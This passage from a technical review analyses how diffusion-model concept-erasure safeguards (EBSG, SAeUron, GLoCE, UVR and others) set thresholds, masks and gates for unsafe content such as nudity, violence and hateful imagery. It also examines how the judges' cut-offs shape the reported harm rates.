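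| Taylor Swift | 0.50 | 0.388 | 0.19 or lower |

These limits are much lower than the published thresholds and nearly the same for the two concepts. They would probably rise with a more demanding set of harmless pictures. MS-COCO consists of photographs, so a test on it can't show whether a threshold of 0.22 would flag a Monet painting. The limits also apply only to the first step, and a full test would have to cover every step at which UVR intervenes.

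The number of harmless pictures matters as well. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the obvious approach, which is to set the threshold so that 5 percent of the sample lies above it. On new data, the true false-positive rate exceeded 5 percent about half the time. Their correction allows fewer false positives in the sample. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate is at most 5 percent, a developer with 1,000 harmless pictures should let only about 38 of them score above the threshold, instead of 50. The smallest sample that can give this assurance at all satisfies

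$$(1-0.05)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives 59 pictures, none of which may score above the threshold. For a limit of 1 percent, the minimum is 299.

Yang and colleagues' localization tests suggest how a common 5 percent limit on the false-positive rate would affect the other four concepts, if the reported rates are per picture and come from the published thresholds. The threshold for nudity would rise slightly, and those for Pikachu and blood could come down. The weapons detector had a false-positive rate of 18 percent, so its threshold would have to rise, and assuming bell-shaped scores, its hit rate would fall from 88 percent to about 67 percent. A fixed false-positive rate protects harmless pictures equally from every concept's detector, but the weapons detector would miss more weapons because their scores overlap with those of harmless pictures.

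Li, Wu and colleagues apply this kind of selection in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (October 2026). They train a separate detector for each concept and each image model. The detector reads internal activations at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then decides once whether to stop the whole generation, so its threshold is a trigger threshold and there is no mask. To set the threshold, they score 200 harmless prompts held out from training. The detector stops a new generation if at most 14 of those 200 scores equal or exceed its own, which limits the average false-positive rate to 7.5 percent. With only 200 prompts, the true rate for any one detector could easily be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent.

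Their main results do not test this threshold. To compare methods fairly, they reset every detector to a false-positive rate of 5 percent on 300 other harmless prompts. At that rate, the detectors caught between 95 and 100 percent of the I2P nudity prompts across five image models, but only 83 to 92 percent of the I2P violence prompts. Some of the gap may arise because many I2P prompts do not reliably produce the harm they are listed under.

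## Example-Based Spatial Guidance: a separate trigger for each concept

The detectors that Li, Wu and colleagues train stop a generation as soon as they fire. A trigger can also start a local correction and let the image finish. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (EBSG), Kil, Nam and colleagues at KAIST (2026) do this without changing the image model's weights. They give each concept its own trigger threshold, which determines when to intervene, and a soft mask, which determines where.

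Tuning the settings for each concept clearly improves the results, but the trigger threshold may account for little of that gain. The best threshold for a concept also changes with the prompts and the image model.

### Splitting a concept into families

For each unsafe concept, EBSG uses a pack of example words and images, divided into visually distinct families. Violence has four: blood and gore, weapon attacks, physical combat, and dramatic distress, which covers severed limbs and corpses. Each family pairs unsafe phrases with safe counterparts, such as "knife attack" with "handshake", and "blood splatter" with "clean scene" or "empty room". EBSG averages the vectors within each family, which removes differences in wording but keeps the shared meaning.

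Averaging across families would lose more. Suppose the corrections for four families, such as turning blood into a clean scene or a weapon into a handshake, are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their average pushes only a quarter as hard in the direction that a bloody region needs, and equally hard in each of three directions unrelated to blood. EBSG averages text vectors rather than corrections, so the real effect won't follow this arithmetic exactly.

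Kil and colleagues tested this by pooling each concept's families into one average and keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model labeled each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation, or not relevant (showing nothing from the concept's subject area). The success rate counts safe images and partial violations as successes. Pooling lowered the average success rate across the seven I2P categories from 73.6 to 67.6 percent. The rate fell by 11.6 points for self-harm and 10 points for illegal activity, but did not fall for sexual content.

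Pooling raised full violations only slightly, from 12.1 to 12.6 percent, but it raised irrelevant images from 14.3 to 19.8 percent. So families seem to help mainly by keeping the image on its subject, as one would expect if the pooled correction pushes in unrelated directions.

### What the cosine puts on a common scale

The trigger compares two directions in the model's noise estimates. With $p$ for the user's prompt and $h$ for the unsafe concept, it computes

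$$\cos(d_p,d_h)=\frac{d_p\cdot d_h}{|d_p|\,|d_h|},\qquad d_p=\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z),\quad d_h=\epsilon(z,h)-\epsilon(z)$$

SP-Guard uses the same kind of cosine to set the strength of its guidance, whereas EBSG compares the cosine with a trigger threshold $\tau_h$ at every step. Once the cosine exceeds $\tau_h$, even briefly, guidance stays on for the rest of the generation, so a lower threshold can trigger guidance for more pictures and start it earlier.

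EBSG computes the vector for $h$ by averaging over a short list of detection words, which it keeps separate from the families. For violence, the detection words are "violence", "bloody scene", "weapon" and "fight".

Dividing by the two lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle. If the words for one concept shift the noise estimate twice as far in the same direction, the cosine stays the same. This removes the difference in scale that affects Safe Latent Diffusion's cut-off and UVR's dot products. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and one of 0.35 to about 70 degrees.

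The cosine does not adjust for how closely harmless prompts align with a concept. Both directions are computed by subtracting the same noise estimate for an empty prompt, which can make unrelated texts look similar. Suppose the three noise estimates share a common part and differ from it by independent amounts of equal size. The cosine is then 0.5, even though the prompt and concept are unrelated. If the concept's deviation is twice as large as the other two, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. A threshold of 0.5 would equal the typical harmless score for the first concept and be well above it for the second.

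This simplified calculation shows why a cosine may still need a different threshold for each concept. Kil and colleagues publish no cosine values for harmful or harmless prompts, so it is unclear how far apart the two groups are.

### A soft mask

After the trigger fires, EBSG computes cross-attention maps for every family. A text probe uses the family's unsafe phrases, and an image probe uses its example pictures. After the same min-max scaling as in Detect-and-Guide, a smooth curve turns each map $A$ into a mask:

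$$M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(A-\beta)}}$$

The midpoint $\beta$ is the attention value at which a location gets half of the full correction. The steepness $\alpha$ is 10 for every concept. At each location, EBSG takes the larger of the two probes' mask values, gives the location to the family with the highest value, and adds

$$s_h\,M\,(d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{harm}})$$

to the noise estimate. The correction steers the region away from that family's unsafe phrases and towards their safe counterparts, with the guidance scale $s_h$ setting its strength.

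A soft mask avoids the sharp jump at UVR's threshold, but it also corrects the background. For sexual content, the text midpoint is 0.10, so even a location with an attention value of 0 has a mask value of 0.27. Multiplying this by the guidance scale of 20 gives a background strength of 5.4. The ordinary guidance towards the prompt has a scale of 7.5, though the two scales multiply different directions. For violence, the midpoint is 0.30 and the lowest mask value is 0.05, which gives a background strength of about 1.1.

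The trigger therefore has to provide most of the protection for harmless pictures. It also keeps the false peaks that min-max scaling creates for absent concepts from affecting the image, because EBSG ignores a concept's maps until its trigger has fired. False peaks remain within an active concept, so a weapon family can mark part of a bloody scene that contains no weapon.

### Settings and results for each concept

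The table gives the tuned settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The I2P results come from 60 prompts per category, chosen for high scores from the Q16 classifier. The nudity row gives the range of results across four adversarial sets of 79 to 1,000 prompts each. Arrows go from the unprotected model's result to the result with EBSG.

| Concept | Trigger threshold | Text midpoint β | Guidance scale | Success | Full violations | Not relevant, with EBSG |
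|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, adversarial | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20 | 25–64% → 84–97% | 33–74% → 1–15% | 0–1% |
| Sexual content | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20 | 68% → 98% | 28% → 2% | 0% |
| Violence | 0.35 | 0.30 | 22.5 | 37% → 88% | 62% → 5% | 7% |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 43% → 58% | 55% → 28% | 13% |
| Shocking | 0.60 | 0.15 | 27.5 | 15% → 93% | 85% → 3% | 3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25 | 32% → 47% | 65% → 15% | 38% |
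| Harassment | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30 | 25% → 63% | 73% → 15% | 22% |
| Hate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 27.5 | 25% → 67% | 73% → 17% | 17% |

The image probe has separate midpoints, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50. Kil and colleagues chose the best combination of settings for each concept and model using small held-out sets of prompts. They do not report the size of these sets or the measure they used to compare settings.

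Success rates are low for different reasons in different categories. For illegal activity, most failures are images that no longer show anything relevant, so a more sensitive trigger would probably not help. For self-harm, more than a quarter of the images remain full violations. Self-harm also has by far the lowest guidance scale, perhaps because stronger guidance produced irrelevant images on the held-out prompts.

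The differences between concepts don't easily explain the trigger thresholds. Violence has the lowest threshold, possibly because its four detection words are varied and a prompt about one kind of violence may match their average only partly. But the words for illegal activity ("drugs", "crime", "contraband" and "illegal activity") are also varied, and its threshold is 0.60. Nudity uses the same detection words throughout, but its threshold is 0.50 for the I2P prompts and 0.60 for the adversarial ones.

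This dependence on prompts is clearer on FLUX. All seven I2P categories use a trigger threshold of 0.50 and a text midpoint of 0.15, while all four categories of MJA, a set of metaphorical prompts, use a trigger threshold of 0.60. Only the guidance scale varies between the I2P categories, from 0.75 to 2. Average success on I2P still rose from 50.2 to 80.5 percent, and ranged from 60 percent for illegal activity to 100 percent for sexual and shocking content.

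On Stable Diffusion 3, the order of the concepts changes. Illegal activity has a threshold of 0.40, the same as self-harm and harassment, while violence has a threshold of 0.50 or above. A developer therefore can't reuse a concept's threshold on a new model. An operator also doesn't know in advance whether a user will write plain or adversarial prompts.

### How much the separate trigger contributes

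Kil and colleagues tested different values only for the guidance scale, and only on sexual content. They report no such tests for the trigger threshold or the mask midpoints. The success rate stayed at 96.7 percent or higher for guidance scales from 10 to 100 and fell to 73.3 percent at 500. Sexual content is the easiest of the seven categories, so the others may tolerate much less variation.

Two other experiments give indirect evidence. In one, all seven concepts shared a trigger threshold of 0.50, midpoints of 0.20 and a guidance scale of 22.5. The other removed the trigger, so guidance ran at every step. The table compares their success rates with those of the tuned version.

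| Concept | Tuned settings | Shared settings | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Shocking | 93.3% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Harassment | 63.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| Average | 73.6% | 66.0% | 63.8% |

The seven concepts lost an average of 7.6 points when they shared settings, but the trigger is unlikely to be the main reason. Sexual content, self-harm and harassment already used the shared threshold of 0.50, so only their midpoints and guidance scales changed. They still lost an average of 10.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the four concepts whose trigger thresholds also changed. Self-harm lost the most, and its guidance scale tripled.

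These differences are small in absolute terms. With 60 prompts, each image accounts for 1.7 points, and the drop for hate amounts to two images. The shared settings still beat TRCE, a model-editing method and the strongest other method in the comparison, which averaged 64.8 percent. Safe Latent Diffusion's Max configuration averaged 39.5 percent.

Without any trigger, full violations for shocking content rose from 3.3 to 35 percent, even though the model received more guidance. Strong guidance in the first steps, before the picture has taken shape, may produce distorted bodies that the judge counts as shocking, but the paper does not test this.

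The trigger also protects harmless pictures, though not completely. The CLIP score on harmless MS-COCO captions was 0.265 for the unprotected model, 0.255 with EBSG and 0.240 with EBSG but no trigger. The first two scores would be identical if the trigger never fired on harmless captions, so it evidently fires on some. Kil and colleagues don't report how often this happens for each concept, and an operator would need those rates to judge whether the seven thresholds are equally strict.

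### When two concepts claim the same location

EBSG can remove several concepts at once, each with its own trigger. At each location, the correction comes only from the family with the highest mask value among all families of the triggered concepts.

Mask values can be compared fairly across concepts only if they mean the same thing for each one. Min-max scaling gives every map the same lowest and highest attention values, but a map that spreads over the whole scene will have higher values in between than one with a narrow peak. Differences between the midpoints can also bias the comparison. Suppose a bloodstained shoulder has an attention value of 0.40 for a violence family and 0.30 for a sexual family. With the text midpoints in the table, violence gets a mask value of 0.73 and sexual content gets 0.88. Because the sexual family has the higher mask value, EBSG steers the shoulder towards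 "clothed body" instead of "clean scene", even though the location matches violence better.

Kil and colleagues do not say whether their joint runs kept the single-concept midpoints, but their results show that adding one concept can worsen results for another. The table gives success rates, with full violations in brackets.

| Concepts removed together | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
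| Only the one tested | 98.3% (1.7%) | 88.3% (5.0%) |
| Sexual and violence | 90.0% (8.3%) | 63.3% (28.3%) |
| Sexual, violence and shocking | 90.0% (6.7%) | 76.7% (16.7%) |
| All seven | 88.3% (1.7%) | 85.0% (3.3%) |

On violence prompts, adding the sexual pack raised full violations from 3 to 17 of 60 images. This is consistent with sexual families being selected at locations that violence families should correct. Most of the protection returns with more concepts, possibly because the shocking pack has its own family for gory violence, whose safe counterparts remove much of the same content. Hate is the only one of the seven categories with a higher rate of full violations in the seven-concept run than with its own pack alone, at 26.7 percent against 16.7 percent.

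The paper also follows one prompt, for a nude woman covered in blood after a knife attack, tracking the locations where both concepts were active at the start. EBSG assigned 96.6 percent of these locations to sexual families at step 0 and 98.5 percent at step 10. By step 20, it assigned 72.1 percent to violence families. EBSG recomputes the assignment at every step, so a location assigned to one concept early can be assigned to the other later. However, early steps determine much of the layout. One prompt is also not enough to tell whether sexual families generally have higher values or whether the body forms before the blood.

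An alternative rule removes the contest between concepts by letting every triggered concept correct every location. It gives each family a share of its own concept's correction:

$$\tilde M_{h,f}=\frac{M_{h,f}}{\sum_{f'}M_{h,f'}}$$

In the seven-concept test, average success was 73.3 percent with this rule and 73.1 percent with winner-takes-all. Sexual content and hate each gained 5 points, while self-harm and harassment each lost about 5. Competition does not seem to limit the seven-concept version much overall, though it may limit it for hate. Testing sexual content and violence as a pair would be more revealing, but the paper does not run that test with this rule.

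The shares in the formula add up to 1 at every location, including the background. If the code follows the formula exactly, each triggered concept corrects the whole picture at full strength, and the mask only chooses between families. This removes harm about as well as the original rule, which suggests that EBSG's success rates are weak evidence of how accurately it locates anything.

### Hateful imagery

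Kil and colleagues list three families for the hate pack: hate-symbol imagery, dehumanizing memes, and dark or grotesque depictions. They do not name the symbols in the first family. The third describes a mood also found in horror art, so it could match pictures with no hateful content.

The detection words for hate are "white supremacy", "racial slur" and "hateful gathering", none of which names a symbol. This could matter for small emblems, because the trigger computes its cosine over the whole picture. Suppose a badge covers 1 percent of the grid, the two directions agree perfectly there and are unrelated elsewhere, and the noise differences are equally large everywhere. The cosine is then 0.01. If the differences were five times larger inside the badge, the cosine would still be only about 0.20, below the threshold of 0.60. The symbol family would then be used only if the rest of the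 scene set off the trigger.

Example pictures seem to matter more than words for locating hate. Removing the image probe raised full violations from 16.7 to 35 percent, while removing the text probe lowered them to 11.7 percent and left success unchanged. Adding more example pictures made little difference. Success rose from 61.7 percent with one picture to 65 percent with eight or more, a gain of two images out of 60.

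None of these figures measures whether the mask covers a hateful symbol. The paper shows a few attention maps as illustrations and leaves the comparison with hand-marked regions to future work for every concept, including hate. Its hate results also combine symbols, memes and grotesque scenes into one rate, so they can't show how often EBSG removes, for example, a swastika from a flag.

A brief search for other work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that specifically localizes hateful symbols during image generation, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. *DeHate* (2025) comes closest. It builds prompts from hateful terms in tweets, generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 2, and uses attention heatmaps to find the hateful parts. Once a picture is finished, it replaces the pixels that score high on the heatmap with the average colour of their surroundings.

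*Disciplined Diffusion* also works on a completed image, and it targets unsafe content in general. It generates a provisional image that the user never sees, then changes the latent and measures how much each change affects the image's similarity to an unsafe reference. It applies an adaptive threshold to these measurements to create a mask, then blurs the selected regions.

Hateful slogans raise a different problem, because image models with safeguards still tend to copy words from the prompt into the picture. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds the parts of the network responsible for written text and uses them to remove toxic words without changing the rest of the image. The method locates parameters inside the model, not regions of the image, and it would not cover an emblem without lettering.

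## Sparse features and gates fitted to each concept's activations

EBSG's trigger depends on how well a few detection words describe a concept. Other safeguards use activations, the numbers the network computes while generating an image. Their developers generate images with and without the concept, record the activations, and calculate a threshold from the averages. A concept with low scores then gets a low threshold, and developers don't have to search for it by checking finished images.

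Two methods from 2025 are fitted to each concept's activations, one using a sparse autoencoder and the other a gate. Both largely handle differences in scale between concepts but have more trouble with concepts that resemble each other.

### Sparse autoencoders

A feature vector inside a diffusion model is hard to interpret because each of its numbers contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to specialise, for example in ears or paws.

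Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of single cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion. For the vector $x$ at one image location, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The list $z$ has 20,480 entries, 16 times as many as $x$. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives about 8,192 active features per picture on a 16 × 16 grid. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offset $b$ until the reconstruction $\hat x$ is close to $x$.

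Nobody labels the features during training. To find those that belong to a concept, Cywiński and Deja compare pictures that show it, $C$, with pictures that don't, $\bar C$. At each denoising step, feature $i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(C)}{\sum_j \mu_j(C)} - \frac{\mu_i(\bar C)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar C)}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation over all locations in those pictures. A feature that supplies 6 percent of all activation in cat pictures and 1 percent elsewhere scores 0.05. Most features score close to zero, and SAeUron selects only the few with the highest scores.

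During generation, it changes a selected feature's activation $f_i$ wherever that activation exceeds the feature's average over the whole validation set:

$$f_i \rightarrow g\,\mu_i(C)\,f_i \quad\text{if } f_i > \mu_i(C\cup\bar C)$$

The multiplier $g$ is negative, so the decoder subtracts the concept's direction from the vector. SAeUron also adds back whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, which preserves the rest of the image.

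The average is used as a localization threshold and is calculated separately for each feature and denoising step. UVR compares early patches with anchors from the last step, but SAeUron always uses statistics from the step it is correcting.

This threshold is usually very low. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at 10 percent of the locations in cat pictures and is inactive everywhere else. Its average is 0.2 on cat pictures. If one validation picture in 20 shows a cat, the overall average, and so the threshold, is 0.01. Almost any location where the feature is active will exceed it, so the protection of harmless content depends mostly on which features SAeUron selects.

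The strength of the correction adjusts to each concept less well than the threshold does. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by the average activation, but their formula and pseudocode multiply by that average. With $g = -20$, the activation of 2 in the example becomes −20 × 0.2 × 2 = −8, four times the original size. If another concept's activations were half as large, an activation of 1 would become −20 × 0.1 × 1 = −2, only twice the original size. This may be one reason the multiplier needs tuning for each object.

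### One setting for 50 styles, but not for 20 objects

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 painting styles and 20 objects. The benchmark includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these styles and objects, and classifiers that judge the results.

For styles, they used one feature and a multiplier of −1 throughout. The classifier failed to recognise the removed style in 95.8 percent of images and still recognised the other styles in 99.1 percent. For objects, they tuned both settings on validation data and chose from 1 to 30 features, with multipliers from −5 to −30. Removal still succeeded in only 78.8 percent of images on average.

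The results varied widely around that average. For 11 of the 20 objects, the classifier recognised the removed object in fewer than 7 percent of images. For five others, it still recognised the object in at least half. The table shows these five and some of the rest.

| Removed object | Features | Multiplier | Object still recognised | Other objects recognised in under 60% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
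| Cats | 1 | −15 | 0.6% | Dogs 0%, rabbits 3% |
| Dogs | 2 | −20 | 0% | Cats 4% |
| Fishes | 2 | −30 | 2.6% | Rabbits 5%, frogs 11% |
| Frogs | 5 | −5 | 0% | Fishes 49%, rabbits 55% |
| Jellyfish | 25 | −15 | 0% | None |
| Waterfalls | 30 | −30 | 5.6% | None |
| Towers | 25 | −20 | 50.0% | None |
| Butterflies | 3 | −15 | 53.4% | None |
| Trees | 30 | −25 | 67.2% | None |
| Statues | 20 | −30 | 73.0% | None |
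| Humans | 25 | −20 | 91.4% | None |

Removing cats, dogs or fishes took only one or two features, but it also damaged images of other animals. Removing most kinds of scenery and building took 15 or more. Horses and jellyfish took 25 each, so the pattern is loose, and I know of no simple property of an object that would predict its settings.

The classifier has to choose one of the 20 objects, so it can name an object that is no longer in the picture. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for humans. Cywiński and Deja say that complicated classes such as humans are harder to remove.

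Cywiński and Deja also varied the number of features and the multiplier for cats, dogs and towers, and averaged the removal rates. With a multiplier of −15, one feature gave a rate of 22 percent and 15 features gave 94 percent. Setting the selected features to zero removed the object in fewer than 9 percent of images, however many features they chose. With 15 features, strengthening the suppression from −25 to −30 lowered the rate from 94.3 to 78.3 percent. They consider the method robust over a broad range of settings, which is fair for larger feature counts but not for one or two features.

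### Why removing cats also removes dogs

Cywiński and Deja trace the damage between cats and dogs to a feature that responds to the animals' heads. SAeUron selects this feature for both animals during the first 10 of 100 denoising steps. The features it selects later are mostly specific to one animal, but by then the early steps have shaped the picture.

The scoring formula makes this kind of mistake easy. Suppose a head feature supplies 6 percent of the activation in both cat and dog pictures and none in pictures of the other 18 objects. Its average share over the 19 objects other than cats is about 0.3 percent, so it scores 0.057 for cats. A feature that supplied the same share only in cat pictures would score 0.060, which is barely higher, because averaging over 19 objects dilutes the response to dogs.

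Two later methods change how the autoencoder learns. *SAEmnesia* (2025) labels concepts during training and binds each to a single feature. This cuts the search for settings by 96.67 percent, equivalent to testing one combination instead of 30. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept use many features but trains the activation patterns of different concepts to be distinct.

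An autoencoder also needs to be trained on the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the 50 styles, it removed those styles in 99.8 percent of images and the other styles in 51 percent.

### Success on nudity, failure on violence and hate

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained a new autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 everyday captions from MS-COCO and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". On the full I2P set, NudeNet's detections fell from 743 to 18. About half of the original detections were of armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of the other body parts, which matter more, fell from 362 to 8.

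They then tested on the other I2P categories, with Q16 as the judge. The table compares their harm rates with those of Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium configuration.

| Category | Unprotected | SAeUron | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 45.4% | 22.5% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 46.9% | 31.8% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 53.9% | 40.5% |
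| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 36.3% | 22.1% |

SAeUron had essentially no effect on hate, harassment or violence. Cywiński and Deja explain that its features correspond to individual visual elements, such as whiskers, so it can remove nudity or blood but has difficulty with abstract concepts. If that is right, moving the threshold would not help, because no small set of features represents hate.

The training data may also have contributed. If the autoencoder was the same one used for nudity, it was trained on everyday captions and two prompts about naked people, but no comparable prompts about violence. A fairer test would add violent and hateful prompts to the training set.

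*PEAK* (2026), which also uses sparse autoencoders, offers some support for the first explanation. The features it selects for violence respond mainly to blood and injured regions, so they could help with a gory scene but would probably miss a man pointing a pistol when no blood or injury is visible. *PEAK* also shows examples of concept removal on FLUX, a diffusion transformer. Published feature counts and strengths for violence or hate in diffusion transformers are hard to find, so there is little basis for predicting whether SAeUron's uneven settings would recur in them.

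### A gate set by similar concepts

Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compare a concept with its closest neighbours instead of with everything else. Their method, GLoCE, adds a small module to the outputs of the model's layers. At each image location, it computes

$$f(x) = (1-s)\,x + s\,(Px+b)$$

Here $Px+b$ is a replacement vector, formed by removing the main directions of the target concept from $x$ and moving what remains towards another concept. When the target is explicit content, the other concept is "black modest clothes". The gate $s$ ranges from 0, which leaves the vector at a location unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely.

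To set the gate, Lee and colleagues first generate a few pictures of the target and of a more general concept, such as "a celebrity" for a particular actor. They subtract the general concept's average vector $\beta$ from the target's vectors and find the direction $v$ along which the remainder is largest. The score of a location and the gate are then

$$q(x) = \big(v\cdot(x-\beta)\big)^2,\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(q-m)}}$$

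The midpoint $m$ comes from pictures of similar concepts that the model should still be able to draw. (The paper calls these anchor concepts, but they are safe comparisons, unlike the unsafe anchors in UVR.) Lee and colleagues record the highest score among the locations of each picture and set

$$m = \text{mean of the peaks} + c\times\text{variance of the peaks}$$

where $c$ is a chosen tolerance. The slope is

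$$a = \frac{\ln 99}{w},\qquad w = \frac{c}{1000}$$

which makes the gate 99 percent open at a distance $w$ above the midpoint. The slope therefore depends only on $c$. It does not adapt to the concept's activations as the midpoint does.

Suppose pictures of five similar actors have peak scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.2 and their variance is 0.02. With $c = 15$, the midpoint is 1.2 + 15 × 0.02 = 1.5 and the slope is about 306.

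| Score at a location | Gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | under 0.01% | Unchanged |
| 1.49 | 4% | Almost unchanged |
| 1.50 | 50% | Half replaced |
| 1.51 | 96% | Almost fully replaced |

The gate is in effect a hard threshold. Lee and colleagues found that this worked better than a gradual transition when they erased 50 celebrities. With the usual transition width, a classifier recognised the erased person in 1.2 percent of images and the people meant to be kept in 95.2 percent. With a width 100 times larger, the figures were 2.3 and 90.7 percent.

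The midpoint only partly corrects for scale because it uses the variance, which is measured in squared units. If every score in the example were half as large, the mean would be 0.6 and the variance 0.005, giving a midpoint of 0.675 instead of 0.75, which is half the original. The closest neighbour, now peaking at 0.70, would be above the midpoint, and GLoCE would erase part of a person it should keep. Using the standard deviation would avoid this.

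*GRACE* (2026) sets a similar gate without comparison pictures. It averages the features over the whole picture and measures what share of the resulting vector's length lies along $K$ directions linked to the concept. For a random vector with $D$ entries, the expected share is roughly $\sqrt{K/D}$, and *GRACE* places the gate's midpoint a margin above that. With 10 directions and 640 entries, the expected share is 0.125. Dividing by the vector's length removes differences in scale, but harmless pictures don't produce random vectors. A picture of a kitchen knife may score well above 0.125 on the weapon directions, so the margin still has to allow for harmless objects that resemble the concept. Averaging also makes the gate respond to the picture as a whole, so a small weapon might not trigger it.

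### Activation statistics or trial images

GLoCE takes about two minutes per concept on one graphics card. UVR's search, which generates and judges images at every candidate threshold, would take about 12 hours under the assumptions used earlier. SAeUron falls between the two because its activation threshold comes directly from averages, but Cywiński and Deja still chose the number of features and the multiplier for each object by testing. Training the object autoencoder took almost 28 hours, though the same autoencoder works for many concepts.

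GLoCE saves time by placing the midpoint using only the concepts it should preserve. A gate for weapons might use kitchen knives, scissors and tools as neighbours. If their peak scores exceed the scores of most pistols, the midpoint will too, and the gate will leave the pistols in place. The developer couldn't detect this failure from the calculation alone. A search over finished images would show that the harm rate had hardly moved, although it couldn't separate the overlapping scores either. A sensible compromise would be to calculate the threshold from activations, then check it on a modest number of finished images.

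The choice of neighbours matters more than their number. In the celebrity test, Lee and colleagues found that recognition of the people they wanted to keep stayed between 94 and 96 percent with 1 to 16 neighbours per target, but fell to 90.5 percent when they chose dissimilar people as neighbours. Fitting the gate more closely to the target did not help. When they used 16 directions instead of one, the neighbours' scores rose as well, which raised the midpoint, and the erased celebrities remained recognisable in 14.8 percent of images.

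A few pictures may not be enough for other concepts. With nine independent peaks from a bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of the variance is about half the variance. In the example above, that would put the midpoint anywhere from about 1.35 to 1.65, and at 1.35 the gate would erase the closest neighbour. The stable celebrity results suggest famous faces are well separated along the chosen direction. Lee and colleagues tested celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles, so their results don't show whether weapons or hateful symbols are as well separated.

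Preserving a few neighbouring concepts doesn't guarantee that all related concepts survive. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that methods that restrict their changes to the target's region can still weaken related concepts, and adds a step to stabilise those concepts.

Both methods also depend on the denoising steps and the model that produced their statistics. SAeUron keeps separate averages for every step, and its autoencoders, trained on 50 steps, also worked over 100. GLoCE combines vectors from several steps. If scores rise as the noise falls, the highest will come from late steps, and the gate's midpoint may be too high for early ones, when much of the layout forms. After changing models, a developer can refit GLoCE's gates in minutes, but SAeUron needs a new autoencoder, new feature scores and probably new settings for each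 object.

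## How the judge's own cut-offs change the result

Cywiński and Deja measured SAeUron's success on nudity with NudeNet and its failure on violence and hate with Q16. When two concepts have different judges, part of the gap between their harm rates may come from the judges. A single judge can also contribute to the gap if it has a different cut-off for each concept or detects one concept more reliably than another.

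### A difference of 0.01

For objects and characters, UVR's judge is the CLIP score between the finished image and a phrase naming the concept. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.28 for Pikachu, 0.25 for weapons and 0.24 for blood. An image that scores 0.245 for both weapons and blood therefore counts as containing blood but not weapons. Yang and colleagues chose the values heuristically and give no error rates for them.

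Separate cut-offs make sense because a CLIP score depends on the wording of the phrase as well as on the picture. But FLUX's images score only about 0.31 on average against ordinary captions, so all three cut-offs are within 0.08 of the score for a good match, and a small shift in a cut-off can change how many images are classified.

Suppose the scores for weapons and for blood follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average scores can then be calculated from the published harm rates. For weapons, the average is 0.262 without UVR and 0.245 with it. For blood, it is 0.249 without UVR and 0.231 with it. The table shows what the harm rates would be for the same images at neighbouring cut-offs.

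| Concept | Judge cut-off | Harm rate without UVR | Harm rate with UVR | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.24 | 86% | 60% | 31% |
| Weapon | 0.25 (published) | 72% | 40% | 44% |
| Weapon | 0.26 | 53% | 23% | 58% |
| Blood | 0.23 | 83% | 53% | 37% |
| Blood | 0.24 (published) | 68% | 33% | 51% |
| Blood | 0.25 | 49% | 18% | 64% |

Lowering the weapon cut-off by 0.01 raises the harm rate with UVR from 40 to 60 percent, even though the images are the same. Comparing with the unprotected model doesn't cancel the effect, because the relative fall in the harm rate also shrinks. If only the blood cut-off moved, to 0.23, blood would look harder to regulate than weapons. The 60 percent figure depends on a guessed standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the weapon rate would rise to 50 percent, which is still a large change.

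The judge can also affect the localization threshold, because UVR's search lowers τ until one step reduces the harm rate by more than 6 points. Suppose CLIP scores follow the same bell curve and one step lowers their average from 0.252 to 0.248. With a judge cut-off of 0.25, the harm rate drops by 8 points, so the search stops. With a cut-off of 0.27, it drops by only 5 points on the same images, so the search continues. Some of the spread in UVR's published thresholds could come from the judge.

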